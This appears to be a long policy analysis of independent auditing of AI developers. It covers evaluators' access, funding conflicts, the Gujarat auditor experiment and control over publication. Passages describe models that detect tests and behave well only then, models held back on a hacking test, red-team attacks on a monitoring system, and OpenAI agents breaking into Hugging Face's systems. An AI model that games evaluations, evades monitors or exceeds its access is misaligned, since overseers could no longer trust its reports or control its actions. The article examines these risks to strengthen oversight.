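On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems". They would check that the company followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess whether models were aligned during training. Sam Altman replied the same day, calling independent evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and saying "we will do the same". Both statements appear in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development* (2026). The evaluators were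 an important part of Amodei's wider plan for slowing AI development, in which companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models and third parties would confirm that they had (*Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, The Business Times).

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

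Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations. SecureBio is currently in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage. It was also talking to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

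Three kinds of information remain off limits even to METR:

- customer data
- legally privileged information
- model architecture, meaning the design of the network

Privacy is a good reason to withhold customer data from auditors, but doing so makes some promises hard to check. If Anthropic says that it catches customers who try to misuse Claude, METR can attack the safeguards itself or study Anthropic's summaries, but it can't read the conversations to look for misuse that Anthropic missed. Legal privilege could keep more than legal advice from auditors, because companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a serious incident, which can make parts of the record privileged. An auditor should at least report how often the company cited privilege to refuse a request.

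Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It already separates the evaluators from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. But the architecture can matter for safety, because one that let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down would weaken any claim that monitors can read its reasoning. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, which leaves that judgment to Anthropic.

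Apart from these exclusions, the arrangement matches what Amodei promised fairly closely. Nobody can yet confirm that it is permanent.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first phase of embedded assessments on 16 November. The table draws on ITPro and the passages of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Assessor | What it examines | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected released and unreleased models, with their training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions | To judge whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice |
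| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and later its monitoring | To find misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests for models in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes behaviour | To find what the tests lack and how to improve them |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | To help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs |

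Apollo is sending six people for four months. ITPro doesn't give a duration for the other three agreements. OpenAI said that METR's second assessment, which would cover the monitoring, had only been preliminarily agreed.

OpenAI has set tight limits on Apollo's access. UA.News reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. That promise is valuable but hard for Apollo to enforce, because a damaging document may also contain a trade secret, and Apollo can't judge the reason for withholding a document it hasn't seen.

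These agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic, which had promised permanent access at the level of an employee. Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff at all and that none could read Slack, where OpenAI's employees message one another. Tomek Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. He was one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired, so he may hold a grudge. But he knew what evaluators need, because he had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer. In his view, embedded auditing fails if the company hires the auditors "to do a specific job".

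The agreements also leave out much of the purpose Amodei had described. Apollo and METR will examine alignment during training, and Apollo will look for incidents of subversion during internal use. But none of the four has the general task of checking that OpenAI follows its own safety measures.

OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, and does not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds the claim plausible but takes the omission as a sign that the company is retreating from the pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the approved list.

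There is a reasonable case for limiting auditors' access. AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and each additional person with access to a model's code adds an account that a thief could steal. A fixed question can also lead to a more thorough answer than open-ended access. METR sets its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected and can adapt its searches to what it finds, so it may learn more about that run than a visitor with general staff access would. But because OpenAI chose the run, METR could do excellent work and still miss a promise that OpenAI broke during another one.

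### What METR asked developers for

METR published its own proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It concerns the risk of losing control of AI systems, and METR divides the subject into three parts:

1. **Alignment.** How to analyse a developer's internal incidents, and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.
2. **Control.** Whether the AI agents working inside a developer could get away with serious harm without anyone catching them.
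3. **AI research.** How much automation is speeding up the growth of the developer's AI capabilities.

To settle the first of these, auditors need incident reports and training records. For the second, they need to know about the monitoring and have a chance to attack it, and for the third, they need evidence of how the company's researchers work. A model's test scores would not settle any of them.

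METR also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let assessors publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. In Apollo's pilot, if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI would therefore learn of the approach before the employee could report, for example, that a manager had skipped a test. By contrast, Anthropic's terms let staff talk to METR as they would to a colleague.

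Disclosing the limits on auditors' access is a small burden for a developer and helps readers a great deal. For example, a finding of no subversion supports a weaker conclusion if the assessors add that they asked for the records of nine training runs and received four. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess, which would provide some of this information.

METR designed the proposal to measure danger, so an auditor of safety commitments would need to add to it. For example, a developer could cooperate fully on all three parts and still have broken a promise to protect its model weights from theft.

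### Whether six people are enough

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Auditors with employee-level access have as much to read as employees do, he argued, and a team that also designs its own evaluations will spend most of its time keeping up. Based on his experience with security audits, he expects the team to make real findings in the areas it reaches and leave others unexamined.

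Six people certainly can't read everything, but auditors in other fields don't try to. They take samples, and a small sample can reveal a common fault. If a share f of the records shows a breach and the auditors read n records at random, their chance of seeing at least one such record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a developer holds 100,000 test records and skipped a required step in 1% of them. Auditors who read 300 records at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those records. If the developer skipped the step only once, the auditors' chance of finding that record is 0.3%.

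Six people could therefore check whether a company routinely follows its testing procedure, but they would probably miss a single strange event in a vast log, such as one attempt by a model to disable its monitor. They can have an AI system search what they don't read themselves, though at Anthropic the obvious choice would be Claude, which is one of the systems being audited. Release decisions are easier to audit because a developer makes few enough of them for a small team to study every one, and many of the most important promises concern those decisions.

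Sampling also works only if the auditors draw the sample themselves from a complete list. A team with employee-level access might be able to do this. Assessors who see only the models and staff the company has chosen can't treat their findings as typical of the company, however many they see.

Anthropic defends its arrangement by comparing it to banking. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators place examiners inside the bank to spot dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. Krell thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

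The comparison with bank examiners supports having evaluators on the premises, since AI developers, like banks, know far more about their risks than outsiders can. It gives less support to the terms of METR's access. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can't see customer data, whereas bank examiners can go through the files on individual loans and have legal powers to demand records. Krell would treat the arrangement as a pilot until Anthropic adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

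### Passing the test without keeping the promise

More staff and records won't help if auditors rely on a test that the product can detect. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory's instruments were accurate, but the results didn't reflect emissions in normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads with instruments fitted to the cars.

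Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, who wrote that software on purpose, AI developers can give a model a similar habit without intending to, because training rewards a model for what its graders see. A model that can detect when it is being graded could earn its rewards by behaving well only then. Apollo Research reported in July 2026 that reinforcement learning of the kind developers use on real products makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. Visible misbehaviour has been falling in frontier models, and Apollo's result makes it harder to tell whether the models have improved or have learned what graders look for.

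The error can be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks, but never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, evaluators will see it misbehave in 1% of their tests and underestimate the problem tenfold. Running more tests of the same kind would increase their confidence in the estimate without correcting it.

A developer could also game an audit by tuning its model to a well-known test or by giving the auditor a version with stronger safeguards than the one customers receive. If its model held back on the hacking test, the imaginary developer at the start of this section could run the test on time, record the score honestly and add no safeguards. It would have followed its promise to the letter without providing the intended protection.

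Auditors can compare how often a model misbehaves in tests with how often it does so in logs of real use. A large gap would suggest that the tests are misleading. They can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and check the training records to see whether the developer has trained it not to write such suspicions down. METR's team at Anthropic can't see customer data, so it would have to compare test results with logs of the company's internal work. Apollo could do the same at OpenAI, but only for the models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to let it examine.

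## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

An auditor with excellent access may still be lenient with the company that granted it. At present the developer usually picks the auditor, agrees which questions to ask, pays the fee or supplies the models the work needs, and later decides whether to invite the auditor back. This can bias an audit even without a bribe, because an audit involves dozens of small judgements, such as whether a late test was a breach or an oversight, and an auditor who hopes to return has a reason to settle each of them in the developer's favour.

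Let V be the value to the auditor of future work with the developer, and q the chance that a harsh report ends that work. Let d be the chance that somebody exposes a soft report, and L the auditor's loss if that happens. An auditor who thought only of money would write the soft report whenever

q × V > d × L

In an invented example, an auditor expects future work worth $10 million from the developer, and an honest, harsh report has a 50% chance of ending it. That report would cost the auditor $5 million on average. If a soft report has a 2% chance of being exposed, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $250 million to make honesty the better financial choice. Most auditors also have a conscience and care about their professional reputation, but readers of a report can't measure either.

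An evaluator that charges no fee still depends on the developer for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries her remark, also describes how two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, wrote up the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by their findings. To their credit, they disclosed the pressure, and their account shows that it can affect evaluators who are trying to be fair.

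### Four ways of paying for the work

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. Most of its money comes from foundations and individuals, with some from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. Its first large grant, worth about $17 million, came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. It can therefore lose the goodwill of any one developer without having to lay off staff.

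METR would still lose access if a developer stopped cooperating. It could pay to query the developer's public models, but not to examine unreleased models or training records, which are not for sale. Developers give METR what it calls significant free tokens, the units of text by which they bill for the use of their models, and METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement.

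Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for fair market pay from the parties it works for, because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome, refuses grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules address conflicts in the current evaluation, but they can't remove the hope of another contract, and losing one client matters to an evaluator with only three or four possible clients. Tech Policy Press says many assessors across the field are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies whose products they examine.

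For Accenture, by contrast, the audit fee is a smaller conflict of interest than its other business with Anthropic. Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's embedded evaluation, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such work. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, it would make up only about 0.3% of the firm's revenue over that period, which is around $70 billion a year. But the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide notes, and Accenture makes its money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. An unfavourable report on Claude could therefore damage a product that other parts of Accenture are helping clients use.

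AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, avoids some of these problems because it doesn't carry out audits itself. At launch, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff for two years (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Unlike METR, AVERI has accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. Brundage described these donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI systems and writes standards for them, so it may gain business if audits become common. Some of AVERI's funders therefore have a reason to want more auditing, though this doesn't give AVERI a reason to flatter a particular developer.

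### The evaluators' letter

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on what "meaningfully independent" should mean for embedded evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* gives its minimum terms on commercial ties:

- Frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator.
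- The evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them.
- It should not accept payment or any other reward that depends on what it finds.

The signatories, who numbered more than 200 by October, also want evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

The condition on commercial business covers only "other" business, so a developer may pay for the evaluation itself. Apollo's fees are therefore acceptable, while Accenture's joint business group looks like what the signatories wanted to rule out. The ban on rewards is harder to apply. If a developer renews a contract only after favorable reports, the renewal is a reward for them, but the developer can always give another reason for ending the contract.

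Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI had said in September that developers and assessors should disclose conflicts of interest, which is a weaker requirement because a company can disclose a conflict and keep it.

The same organisation can meet Anthropic's criteria but not the letter's, or the reverse. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, so it could satisfy Anthropic's rule on dependence while its joint business with the company breaks the letter's rule on commerce. METR easily satisfies the letter's rules on money, but its team at Anthropic relies on the company for desks, computers and models. On a strict reading of Anthropic's rule, that is operational dependence, although no embedded evaluator could avoid it. Anthropic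 could remove the commercial difference by adopting the letter's condition, but it would then have to find a different evaluator or end its joint business with Accenture.

Anthropic concedes that the present arrangement isn't ideal and says that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Its agreement with Accenture is non-exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

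### Former colleagues, friends and donors

METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and its staff include people who have worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center under Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI employee. In September 2026 Christiano announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

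Evaluators also leave to work for developers. Few people have both the technical and governance skills that an audit needs, and Kahn notes that the companies under audit often lure them away with lucrative offers. An evaluator who hopes for such an offer has a personal form of the conflict described above, which rules about the employer's funding would not remove.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered conflicted, and that METR might have to withdraw by that standard. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there.

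The comparison with accountants is fair, but large accounting firms can replace a conflicted partner with one of hundreds of others. Frontier AI safety is a small field, and someone with no friends or former colleagues in it may not know how a training run can go wrong. It would be more practical to ask METR to keep people with close personal ties to a developer off the relevant team and to publish how many it had excluded. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

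Critics of METR also point to its donors. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Kevin Bass, a Substack author, makes the most detailed allegations, which Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. He alleges that Anthropic shares held by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos had not verified this.

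Parts of the story have some support. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. It estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which would be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving says the shares did not literally go to that organisation, and the latest tax filing for Good Ventures doesn't list Anthropic by name. METR's public list of donors, which is not exhaustive, mentions neither organisation. If money did reach METR this way, it would show a limit of METR's funding rule, which bars gifts from frontier developers' employees but doesn't obviously bar gifts from a foundation that owns shares in a developer. It would not show that METR had softened a report. METR could settle much of the argument by stating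 whether its large donors hold shares in developers.

### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested whether these conflicts change what factory auditors write. The experiment ran for two years with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to commission a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own regulator-approved auditor, who measured the plant's pollution and sent the regulator a report.

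The economists took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned 233 of them at random to a new system. The other 240 carried on as before. The new system made several changes at once:

1. Chance, rather than the plant, determined which auditor a plant got.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so they no longer depended on the plant for money.
3. Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
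4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust from chimneys, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where they were randomly assigned and paid from the pool. That makes it hard to blame the old results on a few dishonest or incompetent people. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others (a standard deviation measures how widely plants differ from one another), and the dirtiest plants made the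 largest cuts.

Under the old system, a favourable report on particulates was weak evidence that a plant complied. Of 100 plants, 41 met the limit, but auditors passed 93. Even if all seven failures were correct, 52 of the passes were false, so auditors passed at least 88% of the plants that broke the rule. A favourable report should have raised a reader's confidence that the plant complied from 41% to only 44%. If an 80% cut in false passes applied to particulates alone, confidence after a favourable report would rise to about 80%.

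The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants in the new system got them all together. In the inequality at the start of this section, random assignment and central payment made q much smaller, since a plant could no longer punish an honest auditor by hiring another. The back-checks raised d. A government that copied only the central payment might get much less than the full effect.

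### From 473 factories to a handful of developers

The same auditors behaved differently under different terms, and this is the finding that applies best to AI audits. It means that a developer doesn't resolve doubts about its evaluator by praising the evaluator's integrity. The regulator's approval of the auditors didn't prevent the false reports.

Random assignment is much harder to copy in frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers and whose evaluators specialise. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough interchangeable auditors to share among them. Nobody would want a lottery to assign SecureBio to look for scheming models or Apollo to assess biological weapons. If only two evaluators suit a task, a random draw gives the developer its favourite half the time. Evaluators will also soon work with the same developers again, so they have a reason not to offend any developer that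 still decides how much access to give.

Developers' worries about secrets could shrink the pool of evaluators further. One measure under discussion, according to a source cited by The Indian Express, would prevent evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Each developer would then need its own team. The rule would protect trade secrets but make each team more dependent on a single company.

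Back-checks could also be used on AI audits if a second evaluator repeated only part of the work. Repeating all of a four-month study of training records would cost about as much as the original, whereas a technician can simply put a second probe into a chimney. The second evaluator could classify the 300 records the first team had read, without seeing that team's answers, or rescore a sample of jailbreaks. A few days of such work would show whether the first team had counted obvious breaches as oversights, but not whether the developer had kept evidence from both teams.

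Pollution is also easier to judge than whether safeguards were "adequate", because a reading of 160 against a limit of 150 is a violation no matter who takes it. Gujarat's regulator could also order plants to close, and that threat probably explains much of why more accurate reports led to cleaner air. Honest audits of AI developers may inform readers better without changing how developers behave.

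Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron shows that when an auditor's ties to a client grow, even the risk of ruin may not keep its audits honest. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing its accounts and about $27 million for other services, including consulting. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts. Enron collapsed at the end of 2001, and by the following year Andersen, which had been one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had all but ceased to exist.

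### What the remedies would cost

**Pooled funds.** Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, which would hire the auditors. No single developer could then end an auditor's income. AVERI's target of $13 million for 14 people over two years works out at about $460,000 per person per year, including overheads. At that rate, 100 auditors would cost $46 million a year. Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, more than four times as much. Recruiting 100 qualified people and persuading developers to give up control of the money would both be harder than paying the auditors. If developers appoint the fund's managers, those managers would depend on the companies being audited, and if a government appoints them, the auditors may come under political pressure.

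**Assignment by a third body** takes the choice of auditor away from the developer and largely ends auditor shopping, a practice that makes every favourable report less convincing. The drawback is that a developer might have to open its most sensitive systems to people it doesn't trust. The body could let a developer reject an auditor for a stated security reason, and could publish the number of rejections so that a developer that rejected several in a row would be under pressure to explain why.

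Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be required to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Disclosure takes almost no effort, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A reader who learns about Accenture's joint business with Anthropic still has to guess how much to discount Accenture's report.

**Cooling-off periods.** Brundage and colleagues also propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. After Enron, American law barred an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if one of the company's top executives had recently worked on its audit. Several generations of AI models can appear in a year, so if a researcher leaves OpenAI and waits that long before examining it, much of their useful knowledge will be out of date. Evaluators could instead assign such people to examine other developers immediately,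 if confidentiality agreements allow it.

**Rotation.** The same American reforms made the lead partner on an audit step down after five years. Rotation brings in a fresh view and gives auditors less reason to keep one client happy. But a new team knows the company least well in its first months, and there are too few evaluators in this field to replace whole organisations very often, so it would be easier to change the people and keep the organisation.

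The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to use independent auditors or evaluators. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the text doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai thinks this is a serious gap, and that the absence of accreditation is part of it. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so Desai would benefit from a rule that favoured it.

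She is right about the gap. On the terms she describes, a developer could hire a firm that had helped to design the safeguards under review, give it a narrow task and call the result an independent assessment. Accreditation would close only part of this gap. An accreditation body can confirm that a firm has competent staff and follows its procedures, but it doesn't change who hires the firm. Gujarat's auditors had official approval and Andersen's were licensed accountants, but the companies they audited still hired them. There are also no agreed standards for AI safety audits, so an accreditation body would have little to assess firms against. A strict requirement today could exclude METR and Apollo and admit firms that can inspect security controls but have never studied a deceptive model.

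Desai's proposal is broader than the word "loophole" suggests. She says that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals automatically qualify to assess every part of an AI system, and recommends accreditation only "where appropriate". She also wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria and face independent quality reviews. Those reviews would serve some of the same purpose as Gujarat's back-checks if the reviewers look at evidence and don't just confirm that the paperwork is complete.

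### A standards body for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would develop tests for AI risks and use them on new models before their general release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body.

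FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by fees from the brokerages. It writes rules for them, examines their books and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A similar body for AI could combine most of the remedies above by collecting the levy, assigning auditors, accrediting them and ordering back-checks. It could also recruit technical staff faster than a government department.

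The obvious objection is that the industry would pay for its own supervisor. The largest developers would provide most of the money and expertise, and might write rules that suit them and burden smaller competitors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues instead for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would have outside experts judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The article predicts that the law would create a market for verification that attracts engineers, auditors and eventually insurers.

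More auditors would ease the shortage, but if developers choose among them, auditors could compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and could take their business to whichever agency gave the highest ratings. Competition among the agencies made this problem worse. In a market for AI audits, someone other than the developer would need to choose the auditor, and a standards body could do this.

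FINRA's authority comes from the law. Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, so expulsion puts them out of business. A developer could leave a voluntary body as soon as it disliked the auditor the body assigned.

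## Who decides what is published

Even a fully independent auditor may reach a conclusion that nobody outside the company reads. Most of what an audit finds is confidential, so someone has to decide how much to publish, and the developer usually has a say.

The imaginary developer described earlier promised to test every new model for hacking ability before its own staff used it. An auditor finds a log showing that staff began using a model on 3 March, but the test record is dated 12 March. Over lunch, an engineer mentions that a manager knew about the delay. The auditor's notes now record a broken promise, the evidence for it and an allegation against a manager, and the developer may have different powers over the publication of each.

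### From the auditor's notes to the public page

The auditor writes the first draft, usually knowing that the developer will read it before anyone else. An auditor who wants to avoid a quarrel might call a nine-day delay "a sequencing issue". Readers can't detect this softening because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

The developer then checks the facts. This is sensible because the auditor may have misread the log, and the "staff" who used the model on 3 March may have been the testers. In the strict audit imagined earlier, 35 of the 290 unfavourable reports, about one in eight, concerned pledges the developer had kept. The exchange can also give the auditor new evidence. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, it followed up on arguments in the drafts and obtained more non-public evidence. Both the report and the review were revised several times.

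But a developer can also use the factual check to argue about wording. After feedback from OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Reuters account in The Indian Express. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The two nonprofits said they had removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. Changes in emphasis still matter, because most readers would miss the nine-day delay if it moved from the summary to page 40. The US Government Accountability Office asks the federal agencies it audits to comment on its drafts, and usually prints their replies in the report. An AI developer that disliked an auditor's wording could likewise have its reply printed in the report.

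Security reviewers look for details that would help an attacker. If the test record lists the commands the model used to break into a server, the auditor should leave them out of the published version. The date of the test helps no attacker, but a developer could still call it sensitive. Details can also become less dangerous over time. After METR and Redwood attacked OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, CNA reported. It made sense to withhold a working exploit until OpenAI had repaired the fault. There is less reason to withhold it after the repair, though an old exploit can still help someone find a similar one.

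Trade secrets are harder to handle because the auditor may need to use them as evidence. To check OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety, an auditor would need to know how much the company had, which competitors would also like to know. The auditor could protect that figure by publishing only the share that went to safety. If OpenAI insisted on removing the share as well, it would be hiding whether it had kept the promise.

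Some developers also want to approve the finished text. By then they have had a chance to correct errors and remove dangerous or secret details, so approval mainly gives them power over the conclusions. A developer might reasonably want to check that the auditor made the agreed cuts, but it can do that without the right to block the whole report.

A developer can also weaken a report by answering the auditor's questions slowly, which delays the report until after the model has launched. METR and Redwood finished their work on OpenAI's monitoring on 11 August, and the summary appeared 72 days later, on 22 October. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, and evaluated a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, in the meantime. The evaluators spent some of that time on their own work, so the dates don't show that either company stalled.

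Cutting findings from a report can mislead readers more than blocking the whole report. In the strict audit, a reader who saw a favourable report could be 94% confident that the developer had kept its pledge. If developers blocked all 255 unfavourable reports on broken pledges, that figure would stay the same, though the public would learn of none of those breaches. If they instead removed the adverse finding from a third of those reports before publication, another 85 undeserved favourable reports would join the existing 45, and a reader's confidence should fall to 665 ÷ 795, or about 84%.

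### Secrecy agreements

OpenAI's communications and legal team had the right to approve METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR explains in a footnote that, under an informal understanding with OpenAI, the review would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review, and it was free to publish anything that depended only on information now public. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

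OpenAI seems to have behaved well in this case, but the terms gave readers little protection. An informal understanding is most likely to fail when a finding is so bad that the company invokes its legal rights. It is also hard to see why communications staff, whose job includes protecting the company's image, need to help check for trade secrets.

Some evaluators already work under contracts that can bar them from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Reuters saw one such contract. Technology companies routinely impose such terms on the firms they work with. But nearly all the useful evidence in an audit of safety commitments is confidential, so an ordinary secrecy clause can cover most of the report.

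Evaluators also restrict what their own staff say. Confidentiality rules that METR described in February 2026 allow staff to comment on developers only on the basis of public information, and say they should avoid sweeping judgements outside official communications. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules make it safer for developers to share secrets with METR. They also make METR's official reports almost the only way for its findings to reach the public, so its researchers' silence about a developer is no reason for reassurance.

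METR tried a different procedure for its Frontier Risk Report of early 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. A company has fewer chances to negotiate the wording when it clears the facts before the auditor writes the public text, but it can still withhold a fact on which an adverse conclusion depends.

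### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said developers should have no editorial control over the key findings that evaluators publish, and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. Yet two people told Reuters anonymously that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person familiar with the matter said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have evolved by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings.

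Neither company flatly denied the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, which leaves open whether it wanted them over parts. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

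The developers have a good case for some control over what is published. A report could give a competitor years of expensive research or show a criminal how to get round a safeguard, and a later correction can't undo the disclosure. METR itself calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures. A new evaluator may also misunderstand an unfamiliar system, which is part of why Anthropic wants to approve a newcomer's reports.

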